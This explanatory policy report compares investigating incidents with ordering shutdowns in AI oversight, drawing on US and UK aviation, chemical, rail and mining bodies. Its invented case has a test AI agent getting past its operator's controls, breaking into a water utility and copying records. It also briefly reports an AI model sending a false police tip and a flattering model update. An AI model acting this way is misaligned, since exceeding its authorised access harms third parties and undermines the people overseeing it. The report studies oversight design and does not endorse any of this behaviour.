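# Separating incident investigation from shutdown enforcement in AI oversight bodies

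## What do incident investigators and shutdown enforcers each do?

Incident investigators try to find out what happened in an accident or near miss, and why, to prevent a repeat. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have. Enforcers use legal power to compel or punish, through orders, fines, licence suspensions or court action. One kind of enforcement is the shutdown order, a binding instruction from a public authority to stop, suspend or withdraw a system. An AI company that receives one must stop running a model or cut off access to it.

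Some governments give the two jobs to separate bodies. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but cannot ground a plane, a power that belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at chemical plants but cannot close the plants. Other regulators do both jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, investigates defects in cars and can order a recall.

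In 2026 the choice between these arrangements became a practical matter for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that AI agents under test entered the systems of outside companies, and that some of these incidents led only to limited, voluntary investigations. In June a US government order led Anthropic to take two of its models offline for everyone, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026) by the legal scholar Perez. In November DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a proposal in Congress for a new public body in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

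### Five tasks after an incident

An invented case shows where the two jobs meet. A frontier developer tests a model as an agent, which can use software tools as well as write text. The test version has fewer safeguards than the version on sale, and its task is to break into a practice network. An engineer has mistakenly left a gateway open, and the agent goes through it to the internet, finds a working password for a water utility and copies the utility's maintenance records. Nobody is harmed. The same model, with its safeguards on, already has millions of users. Six months earlier, a public agency gave it a clearance, an official decision that it could operate.

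When an AI incident occurs, someone has to detect and report it, preserve the evidence, establish the cause, decide whether to stop the system, and decide when it may restart. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance drawn up in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out a similar sequence. It covers detection, evidence collection, shutdown, checks on containment before an agent resumes work, and notice to government. Under the guidance, the developer carries out these steps. A public body would need legal powers to do the same work, and legislators can divide those powers among different agencies.

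Detection comes first, and it can be slow. In the invented case, the utility's staff spot a strange log-in and block it without knowing who is behind it. The developer recognises its own agent only several days later, when it reads the test logs. Hoefer (2026) describes a longer delay in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic detected it in late September. Reporting comes next. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define it as formal notification to a designated authority. They distinguish it from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

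NIST, NSA and CISA would classify the water-utility break-in as a "control incident", because the agent took significant actions that nobody had told it to take and got past its operator's controls. If a monitor had caught the agent at the open gateway, the event would have been a near miss. If a hacker had planted the instruction to attack the utility, the definition would not cover the agent's actions. So the right label can depend on a cause that nobody knows on the first day.

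Evidence about an AI agent is mostly data on the developer's servers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts what investigators need into three groups: activity logs (the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its actions), documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers may delete such data on a schedule. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a usage policy violation. Under a 30-day limit, the log of an incident that took as long to surface as the Philadelphia tip would be deleted before anyone looked for it.

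Investigators may also want to rerun the incident, which requires the same model version and software environment. Shutting down a model by deleting it can therefore damage an inquiry. Perez describes a 2021 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete the models it had built from its users' biometric data.

Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators establish cause by tracing a chain through system factors, contextual factors and "cognitive errors". System factors are choices in training and design. In the invented case, the developer's training may have rewarded success however it was achieved. Contextual factors are conditions in the agent's setting, such as the open gateway and the exposed password. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how an agent takes in information, decides and acts, and the term does not imply a humanlike mind. The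 agent may have treated the utility's network as part of the exercise, for example. Each kind of cause needs a different fix. Investigators may not be able to tell from logs which mattered most, since a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its output. Developers can be unsure too. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

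Deciding whether to stop the system raises four other questions, according to Perez: what it is technically possible to stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In the water-utility case, the developer has already ended the test, so the remaining decision is about the version on sale. The authority could order the developer to withdraw the model, or only to cut off its network tools. Car regulation offers a precedent for the more limited order. The 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature was a software update, and every car stayed on the road. A regulator that cannot tell how far a fault extends will struggle to limit its order in this way. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension".

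Enforcers' legal authority to stop an operation also varies. The FAA can ground a fleet by its own order. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only inform the employer and workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court to act.

The last task is deciding whether to let a stopped system run again, which requires someone to specify a repair and then check it. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* ended a twenty-month grounding in November 2020. An accompanying directive required corrective action on each existing US aircraft before further flight, and airlines also had to put their pilots through new training. The equivalent for the water-utility case might be closing a gateway, retraining the model and having outsiders repeatedly try to provoke the same behaviour. Existing AI rules give little guidance on this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance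 instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven had binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

Investigators preserve evidence and establish the cause of an incident. Enforcers decide whether a system must stop and when it may restart. These decisions are enforcement because they change what the developer may lawfully do. Detection and reporting serve both groups, since one notice can lead to an inquiry and a shutdown order on the same day.

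### Quick fact-finding and the slow inquiry into causes

An emergency shutdown order requires quick fact-finding, which is different from an investigator's slow inquiry into the causes of an incident. The need for facts in both jobs therefore doesn't show that one agency must do both.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on quick fact-finding. On March 13, 2019, days after the second of two crashes within six months, the FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) barred US airlines from flying the model, effective immediately. A week later, the FAA (2019) explained in a notice to foreign aviation authorities that it had acted because the crash investigations had produced new information indicating "some similarities" between the two crashes. Nobody had yet determined the cause, but the FAA had sufficient grounds to suspect a shared fault in an aircraft that was still carrying passengers.

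An inquiry into causes takes far longer. A UPS cargo plane crashed on take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing three pilots and twelve people on the ground. In *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, Funk (2026) reported in July 2026 that the NTSB might not publish its final report until late 2026 or early 2027, although it had already held two days of hearings. The board had to work out why a part in the engine mount failed, why inspections missed it, and how to divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the airline, a maintenance company and the FAA itself.

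In the water-utility case, the urgent question is whether the version on sale could do the same thing to someone else. A capable team with access to the model might answer that in days. It could take many months to establish why the training produced the behaviour and why the agency's clearance tests missed it.

Approving a restart takes more knowledge than ordering an emergency stop, but less than a full account of causes. Perez points out that neither the 737 MAX nor the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents, had to wait for a completed accident investigation before flying again. Their return depended on proof that the risk was gone. An agency with the power to order a shutdown therefore needs engineers who can judge a hazard and test a repair, but it does not need to write the final accident report.

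A shutdown authority needs evidence quickly, and separating it from investigators could do damage by delaying that evidence. The FAA acted on similarities between crashes that the investigations had revealed. If an AI shutdown authority had to wait for an investigator to pass on a developer's logs, it could lose critical days. Perez judges that courts and agencies are least equipped to deal with catastrophic harm that unfolds faster than they can act.

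### Combined bodies and the separated model

A combined body is one agency that both investigates incidents and can order shutdowns. In the water-utility case, it would receive the report, copy the logs, order the model's withdrawal if it saw fit, write the account of causes and decide on the restart. Under the separated model, investigators would copy the logs and write the account of causes but have no enforcement power. A different agency would run its own quick check, issue any shutdown order, and later receive the investigators' recommendations, which it could decline. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported a dispute over such recommendations. After a mid-air collision killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA and rejected the FAA's response to 11 of them.

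The enforcer often also grants clearances. The FAA, for example, certifies aircraft as well as grounding them. When an aircraft it certified crashes, the FAA, unlike the NTSB, has its own decision at stake. If one AI body investigated incidents, enforced shutdowns and cleared models for release, the people writing its incident reports would work for the agency whose clearance was in question.

### Defensive bias, overcaution and persuasion

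Defensive bias means gathering or weighing evidence to protect one's own earlier decisions from blame. In the water-utility case, a combined body's investigators might write at length about the open gateway, which was the developer's mistake, and pass quickly over the clearance tests, which their colleagues ran. The FAA's conduct in March 2019 is a possible real example. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described the grounding as a retreat from a strategy of reaffirming the aircraft's safety while regulators in dozens of other countries grounded it. The FAA had certified the aircraft and was the last major aviation regulator to ground it. But it acted only two days after China, the first to do so, and an agency that was simply waiting for data to connect the two crashes would have behaved the same way.

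A body can also be biased toward defending a stop it has already ordered. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the moratorium and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that the department then withdrew its order and issued a second one to the same effect. The officials may have wanted to save face, or they may still have believed that drilling was unsafe.

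Overcaution is a separate problem, in which an agency stops too much because it expects more blame for missing a danger than for stopping a model needlessly. It requires no earlier decision, so even a new agency could be overcautious. After an agency has cleared a model, defensive bias favours leaving it running, while overcaution favours stopping it. Once the agency has stopped the model, both favour keeping it off, and an outsider would have trouble telling them apart. Some excessive stops have neither cause, such as the suspensions Japan AISI warns of, which come from not knowing how far a fault extends. Better evidence would help there, whichever agency held the power to stop.

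As a risk in oversight, persuasion means that the party being judged uses argument, selected evidence or pressure to influence the decision more than the facts warrant. A developer that hands over complete logs to prove that the version on sale cannot reach outside networks is informing the agency. If it hands over only the reassuring logs and adds that withdrawing the model would leave hospitals without a system they use, it is persuading the agency in this sense.

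The Louisville crash shows how hard it can be to tell persuasion from honest error. UPS told the NTSB that it had never required detailed inspections of the part that failed because Boeing had said, incorrectly, that such a failure would not endanger the flight. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearings that they had also misunderstood the risk. UPS has an obvious interest in blaming Boeing, and the officials' admissions point to honest error on all sides. Boeing's assurance would count as persuasion only if the company had selected or pressed its evidence to obtain a lenient answer.

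## Why can the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board not enforce anything?

Congress deliberately kept enforcement powers away from the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Both can force companies to hand over evidence, but neither can fine a company, suspend a licence or close a plant. Legislators and public inquiries have given three reasons for separating investigators from enforcers. An agency should not investigate its own decisions, witnesses speak more freely to people who cannot punish them, and investigators find more causes when they are not looking for someone to blame. Congress relied almost entirely on the first reason when it made the NTSB independent in 1974. A Senate committee gave all three when it proposed the CSB in 1989.

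### How US aviation separated investigators from regulators

American air-accident investigation began in the department that regulated aviation. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* traces it to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, in which Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate the causes of aircraft accidents. It also licensed pilots and aircraft, wrote the safety rules, and ran the beacons that guided pilots across the country, so investigating a crash could mean examining the department's own work.

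Two crashes damaged public trust in this arrangement. In March 1931 an airliner broke up over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. The department usually kept its findings private, but under public pressure it offered several explanations before settling on a weakness in the wooden wing. It then barred a group of similar Fokker aircraft from carrying passengers. In May 1935 another airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce mainly blamed the airline and the weather forecasters, while a Senate committee blamed the bureau's own navigation aids. The senators were hardly neutral, having lost a colleague, but the bureau could not settle the dispute because it was judging its own equipment.

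Congress tried a separate investigator in 1938, when it created a three-member Air Safety Board within a new Civil Aeronautics Authority, as Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* recounts. The board could investigate and recommend, but it could not make rules. President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it after less than two years, in a 1940 reorganisation. The new Civil Aeronautics Board took over investigations while also writing safety rules and regulating the airlines' business. In 1958 Congress moved safety regulation to the agency that became the FAA and left investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

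The NTSB took over accident investigation in 1967, inside the new Department of Transportation. The board was legally independent and used the department only for staffing, budgeting and similar services. But the FAA was now part of the same department and shared a headquarters building with the board. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), the FAA's two most senior officials asked the board in October 1970 to let the FAA revise accident reports before publication. They objected to a draft that held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 mid-air collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. The committee was "appalled" that the officials had tried, and thought the shared department and building had made the request seem reasonable to them.

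The committee also accused the White House of interfering. Aides had pressed the board's chairman to remove its executive director, a career civil servant, and had installed a former Senate aide with no aviation safety experience to do nearly the same job. In 1973 a department official warned that the administration would "discipline" Republican board members if the annual report contained unwelcome statements. Board members disagreed about the warning. The chairman, John Reed, wrote that it concerned only whether the board belonged inside the department, and that the official later told him to ignore the threat. Another member, William Haley, wrote that Reed had also passed on a request to avoid public criticism of the FAA.

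None of this proves that anyone succeeded in changing an accident report. The FAA's attempt failed, and Haley and two other members wrote that they knew of no attempt by the Secretary of Transportation to influence their findings. Part of the committee's argument was that appearing independent mattered as much as being independent. The board had made the same argument in its annual report for 1971, where it reported no infringement of its independence by the department but said that the public's belief in one did nearly as much harm.

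Congress explained why it made the NTSB independent in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which is part of *Public Law 93-633* (1975). It found that the board had to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulated, keep those agencies' rules and practices under review, and reach conclusions that might be adverse to the agencies or their officials. Congress declared that no federal agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The board left the Department of Transportation on April 1, 1975.

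This finding is about self-investigation. Congress did not mention frank witnesses or the harm done by looking for culprits. It left enforcement powers with the Secretary of Transportation and the FAA without explaining why the board should lack them. The Senate committee had wanted to give the board more influence, though no regulatory power, by letting it take part in other agencies' safety proceedings as an advocate. Congress left that provision out of the final Act.

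### The NTSB's legal powers, step by step

Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft, along with certain accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. Its aviation investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, concludes that someone may have caused the accident intentionally. In that case, the FBI takes priority. Other agencies can still investigate and question witnesses directly, so the FAA does not have to wait for the board before deciding whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

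The board can compel people to cooperate when it gathers evidence. Congress authorised its staff to enter accident sites and inspect records and facilities, and the board can subpoena witnesses and documents. If a company refuses, the board has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The board also draws on experts from the companies involved, which some critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* regard as a source of bias.

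The board then determines the "probable cause" of the accident. Other agencies may help with the investigation, but the law excludes them from this decision. After the Louisville crash, for example, FAA staff can help establish how the engine mount failed but have no vote on whether the FAA's oversight contributed. Under a rule Congress added in 2024, the board must explain the delay to Congress if it has not finished a report within two years. For Louisville, the two years end in November 2027.

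The NTSB's board members have some protection from political pressure. The U.S. Code's *General organization* section provides for five members, with no more than three from the same party, and allows the President to remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Three members make a quorum. The NTSB's board page listed three members in 2026, so one more vacancy could have stopped the board from adopting reports.

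After deciding the cause, the NTSB can recommend changes to anyone, including companies. Only the Secretary of Transportation is required by law to reply, in writing and within 90 days. The 1974 Act allowed the Secretary to adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it, or refuse it. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for any refusal. The board asks other recipients to reply within 90 days too, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but it acknowledges in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it can "only make recommendations and advocate". By its own count, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the recommendations whose files it has closed.

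Finally, the law bars litigants in a damages suit, such as a family suing an airline, from using any part of a board accident report as evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) applies this bar to reports containing the board's own determinations, such as probable cause. The bar does not cover investigators' factual reports, so a jury can learn that a part was cracked but not whether the board thought the crack caused the crash.

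In 1974 the Senate Committee on Commerce justified this rule as a way to keep the board out of the "entanglement" of damages suits, rather than as a protection for witnesses. The rule covers claims for damages and does not mention an FAA action against a pilot's licence or a criminal prosecution. The board and other agencies must also promptly exchange appropriate information about an accident, so an engineer who admits a mistake to the NTSB cannot rely on this rule to keep the admission from the FAA.

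The NTSB's one role in enforcement is to hear appeals. When the FAA suspends or revokes an operating certificate, the holder can ask the NTSB to review the decision. The NTSB can therefore overturn some FAA sanctions, but it cannot impose any.

### The Chemical Safety Board, the EPA and OSHA

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB. Two existing agencies held the enforcement powers. The amendments gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) new authority to make rules to prevent accidental chemical releases, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already enforced workplace safety law.

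The 1989 committee report reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* gives a fuller justification than Congress had given for the NTSB. The committee argued that an agency that both wrote rules and investigated accidents would be slow to admit that its rules had been inadequate. It also argued that such agencies tend to concentrate on violations and neglect causes they cannot punish. For example, if a plant's training met every legal requirement but left workers unable to recognise a dangerous pressure reading, an inspector looking for violations would have nothing to cite. The committee therefore told the CSB to look for every contributing cause, whether or not it broke the law, and to leave blame to the courts. It offered no cases to support its claim about how such agencies behave.

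The committee also wanted the CSB's findings kept out of damages cases. It expected companies to cooperate less if the board's conclusions could appear in suits against them. It also reasoned that the board would often work with weaker evidence than a court requires, so a court should not give its conclusions the weight of ordinary evidence.

The committee also doubted that the EPA would use its new authority over chemical accidents at all if left to itself. Congress could have imposed detailed rules and deadlines, but the committee thought it was too early to know what the rules should be, so it preferred an outside board whose recommendations the EPA would have to answer in public. On this view, a separate investigator is useful even when the regulator has no past decision to protect, because a regulator may also fail by doing nothing.

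The CSB's *Legislative Authority* sets out the board's powers and duties. The board must investigate accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, and it must coordinate with OSHA to avoid duplicating work. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, demand written answers, enter the site, take samples and use the EPA's powers to obtain information. No federal agency or court can review its reports. The board can require companies to report accidents, but the EPA enforces that requirement.

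The EPA and the Secretary of Labor have 180 days to respond to recommendations from the CSB. They may refuse a recommendation if they give reasons. The Secretary of Transportation has half as long to answer the NTSB. The final law added the deadline for the Secretary of Labor, which the committee's draft did not include.

The CSB can include a draft order for a dangerous plant in its recommendation, but only an enforcement agency can issue the order. An AI board with the same powers could investigate the water-utility break-in and draft an order withdrawing the developer's model. Another agency would decide whether to issue it. A 180-day reply period would be useless in an emergency, but the EPA does not have to wait for the CSB. If an actual or threatened release may pose an imminent and substantial danger, the EPA can seek whatever relief is necessary to remove the danger, including through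 a federal court.

The statute protects candour less than the committee's argument might suggest. Only the board's conclusions, findings and recommendations are inadmissible, and only in damages cases. The EPA and the Secretary of Labor can get its records. A company can ask the board to keep a document confidential if publication would harm its competitive position, but officials who administer the Clean Air Act may still see it. So a company that gives the CSB an embarrassing maintenance record may also be giving it to an agency that can fine it.

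The CSB also had to wait seven years after Congress established it for its first funding, which President Clinton signed into law in late 1997, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997). Until then, the United States had no separate investigator for chemical accidents, even though the law already separated investigation from enforcement.

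### Annex 13 and Britain's rail investigators

International aviation rules also separate the search for causes from punishment. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets these rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under the annex, the only objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A country may still prosecute someone over a crash, but only in separate proceedings. Since 2016 the annex has required countries to make their investigators independent of their aviation regulators.

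Annex 13 protects sensitive evidence more directly than the American bar on using reports in damages suits. Countries may not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for purposes other than investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to investigations. A narrower American protection, the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* section, generally prevents litigants from obtaining parts of recorder transcripts that the NTSB has not published. ICAO cannot force a country to follow the annex, and governments may notify it of where their practice differs from the international standard.

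Britain separated rail investigation from enforcement after a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, west London, in October 1999 and hit another train, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. At the time, the Railway Inspectorate approved new equipment, enforced safety law and investigated accidents. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the inspectorate for pursuing safety problems with too little vigour and trusting the industry too much. He recommended a separate investigator, partly because a crash investigation might have to examine the regulator's own conduct.

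Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) in the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003, and the branch began work in 2005. Its inspectors can enter railway property, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. The Act forbids the branch to determine blame or liability, but the branch may report a cause even if readers will infer blame from it. Regulations made in 2005 restrict the disclosure of witness statements. Another body, the Office of Rail and Road, now has the power to prosecute companies or prohibit dangerous operations.

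The RAIB is part of the Department for Transport, although it runs its investigations independently. Congress rejected a similar arrangement for the NTSB in 1974. But the early NTSB was in the same department as the FAA, whereas the regulator that the RAIB is most likely to criticise is outside the Department for Transport.

### How far the three reasons apply to shutdown powers

The argument against self-investigation appears in the 1974 Act and the Senate's 1989 report, and it underlies Annex 13's independence rule and Cullen's recommendation. It applies whenever the investigator's own agency may have contributed to the accident. In AI oversight, it would be strongest against a body that investigates systems it has cleared. A body that could order shutdowns but had never granted a clearance would have no past decisions to defend until it made its first decision about a shutdown. If it let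 the model in the water-utility case keep running and the model then broke into a hospital, its investigators would have to examine their own agency's choice.

Candour was central to the Senate's case for keeping the CSB's findings out of damages suits, and it also explains why Annex 13 and the British regulations protect evidence. Congress did not rely on it in its 1974 findings. Separate agencies do not guarantee candour, because an investigator may have to share its records with an enforcer, as the CSB does. A combined body could offer witnesses more protection if the law gave them a safe harbour, a promise that the government would not use candid reports to punish the person or firm that made them. But a safe harbour would be hard to extend to shutdown orders, because a legislature can promise not to fine a developer for admitting that its model is dangerous but can hardly promise to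 leave the model running. The developer may fear losing its main product more than any fine.

The 1989 report, Annex 13 and the RAIB's statute all put finding causes ahead of assigning blame. The 1974 Act requires the NTSB to find a probable cause but contains no general ban on assigning blame. The preference for causes over blame is a stronger argument against letting investigators punish than against letting them stop an activity. A fine normally requires proof that someone broke a rule, which can narrow an inquiry to violations. A shutdown order may require only evidence of danger. The FAA did not have to show that Boeing or an airline had broken the law before it grounded the 737 MAX.

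## Do regulators that investigate accidents protect their own earlier decisions?

Regulators that investigate accidents sometimes give accounts that favour their own earlier decisions. The best evidence comes from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which both regulates mines and investigates accidents. It had regulated two coal mines where disasters occurred in 2007 and 2010, and in both cases outside reviewers held MSHA more responsible than its own investigators had. The evidence points more to investigators asking narrow questions and emphasising what favoured their agency than to concealment.

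Separating investigators from enforcers does not fully remove a regulator's incentive to protect its earlier decisions. Other bodies investigated the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, but the FAA still had its own certification of the aircraft to defend when it let the plane keep flying.

### How a past decision can affect an investigation

A body that both investigates accidents and enforces shutdowns may have contributed to an accident by clearing the system involved, or by failing to stop a system it never cleared. Its investigators then have to decide how closely to examine their colleagues, and perhaps the managers who control their careers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make a similar objection to AI companies "checking their own homework" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

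Investigators can be biased toward defending their own agency without lying. In the water-utility case, a combined body's investigators could question the developer's engineers harder than their agency's testers, or dismiss an earlier warning as too vague to act on. They would have another motive to defend the agency if it were fining the developer, because admitting that it had approved the design could help the developer's lawyers.

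Hindsight makes it hard to prove that a regulator's investigation was biased toward protecting its earlier decisions. After a disaster, almost any earlier approval looks careless, even to outside reviewers. Proving that an approval was careless also doesn't prove that the later investigation was biased. The strongest evidence of bias would be a document showing that the agency had information that its account of the accident ignored or contradicted. A disagreement between the agency and an outside reviewer is weaker evidence, because honest people can differ about how much a regulator's mistake mattered.

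### Experiments on self-justification

Psychologists have studied a related tendency called escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In the classic experiment, reported in 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Half chose which of the company's two divisions would get $10 million of research money, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly, and gave them all another $20 million to split between the two divisions.

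Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13.1 million on average, compared with averages of $8.4 million to $9.2 million in the other three groups. Poor results led to extra spending only when the students were responsible for the original choice.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. The effect may be real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to show how a safety agency will behave.

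*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves to someone else, and concluded that such accountability can improve thinking or make it worse. It encourages self-criticism mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result. People who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending the commitment.

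A regulator has more reason to be careful if it knows, before granting a clearance, that informed outsiders will examine its reasoning. Investigating the regulator after a disaster is less helpful, because it has already made its decision, everyone knows the result, and the audience is often angry.

Some of this research has failed to replicate. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people escalated less when they expected others to judge how they made a decision rather than how it turned out. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce the original effects in 2021, even though they copied the materials closely and then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the attempt as a failed replication. The laboratory work makes defensive bias plausible, but real investigations are better evidence of whether it occurs.

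### Crandall Canyon, 2007

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, approves mines' safety plans, inspects mines, investigates accidents and fines operators. Its inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area on the spot, a power that ordinary US workplace inspectors lack. After an accident, MSHA can also bar work in the affected area until it has approved the operator's plan.

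On August 6, 2007, coal pillars burst along half a mile of tunnels at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, killing six miners. Ten days later, another burst killed three rescuers, including an inspector from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The operator, Genwal Resources, had been mining the thick barriers of coal on either side of the mine's main tunnels. It used retreat mining, a risky method in which miners remove the coal pillars that hold up the roof as they withdraw. Less than two months before the first burst, MSHA had approved the plan for the area where the six miners died.

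The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog outside MSHA's chain of command, audited the approval. Its report, *MSHA Could Not Show It Made the Right Decision* (2008), called MSHA "negligent" and found that the agency could not show that the approval was right or that the operator had not unduly influenced the process. The local district's procedure for reviewing such plans omitted 12 of the 20 controls that MSHA required.

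The auditors did not try to establish the cause of the collapse. Deseret News' *MSHA deemed negligent* reported that they also did not conclude that the operator had exerted undue influence. The company's employees declined to speak to them, and the auditors could not compel testimony from anyone outside the Labor Department. MSHA accepted all nine of their recommendations but called the word "negligent" misleading.

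MSHA's own accident report, *Fatal Underground Coal Burst Accidents* (Gates, Gauna and colleagues, July 2008), found that the mining plan was "destined to fail". It attributed all four root causes of the first accident to Genwal or its engineering consultant, Agapito Associates. The mine design was unsafe, Genwal did not change it after earlier bursts, miners dug coal that the approved plan required them to leave, and Genwal gave MSHA incorrect information. Gates and colleagues left the review of MSHA's approval process to another team.

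That team's report appeared on the same day, according to MSHA's *Single Source Page for Genwal Resources Inc*. Two retired MSHA managers led the team, with help from five serving MSHA employees. In *Independent Review of MSHA's Actions at Crandall Canyon Mine*, Teaster and Pavlovich (2008) concluded that MSHA's failure to evaluate the plans properly contributed to the first accident.

They described how the approval had gone wrong. In autumn 2006 a district engineer who had finished his degree that May checked the consultant's calculations. He tried to run one of the two computer models but gave up, and neither he nor his supervisor had ever used it to analyse a retreat-mining plan. He still found five inconsistencies, and the district told Genwal that it would not approve the plan as written. His supervisor then resolved all five in phone calls with the mine and kept no record of how. The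 operator may have persuaded the supervisor, a possibility that the case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant illustrates more directly.

Nobody in the district calculated whether the remaining barriers of coal at Crandall Canyon were strong enough. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, did so after the collapse. They used a stability factor, which is the load a barrier can carry divided by the load on it. They recommended a factor of 2.0 for deep mines prone to bursts, and calculated 0.95 and 0.91 for the two barriers.

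The accounts conflict most clearly over a March 2007 warning. MSHA had divided the project into four stages and intended to approve each one only if the previous one went well. On March 10 a large burst forced Genwal to abandon the north barrier. Three months later, MSHA approved retreat mining in the south barrier, although the layout was nearly identical.

Gates and colleagues blamed Genwal for failing to report the March burst properly. They wrote that MSHA had approved the south barrier plan "without the benefit of this critical information". Teaster and Pavlovich agreed that Genwal had broken the reporting rules, but found that MSHA knew about the burst. The district supervisor's notes of a call on March 12 mentioned it, and an email the next day showed that the district manager also knew. On May 15 the district office received a report from the consultant describing "a large bump" and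 heavy damage. MSHA did not investigate the burst before approving the plan on June 15.

The consultant's report is the strongest documentary sign of defensive bias in the case, because it gave MSHA a written description of the damage a month before the approval. Gates and colleagues reprinted the report as an appendix, but their conclusions stressed what Genwal had withheld and gave little weight to what MSHA had received. Their complaint against Genwal still had some merit. Genwal also failed to report bursts on March 7 and August 3, and the supervisor maintained that the mine's general manager had not told him how serious the March 10 burst was, though the manager told investigators that he had described damage that could have killed someone.

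Gates and colleagues may simply have kept to their assignment, which would be an innocent explanation for some of the imbalance. They worked in other MSHA districts or in its technical branch, and they knew that a separate team would examine the agency's conduct. Still, this division of work meant that MSHA's official list of root causes did not include its own approval. MSHA's public summary, *Crandall Canyon Accident Investigation*, also blamed only Genwal and Agapito for the August 6 collapse and listed fines of about $1.6 million and $220,000. The same page shows that in August 2007 MSHA re-examined all the district's retreat-mining plans at depths over 1,500 feet, so it was evidently willing to question its other approvals.

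The conflict of interest was clearer in the second accident. MSHA's head, Richard Stickler, and its coal administrator, Kevin Stricklin, were the main agency officials in charge of the rescue when the second burst occurred. For that reason, the Secretary of Labor appointed retired managers, rather than the agency itself, to review MSHA's conduct. But MSHA's accident report, which covered the same rescue, came from Stricklin's office.

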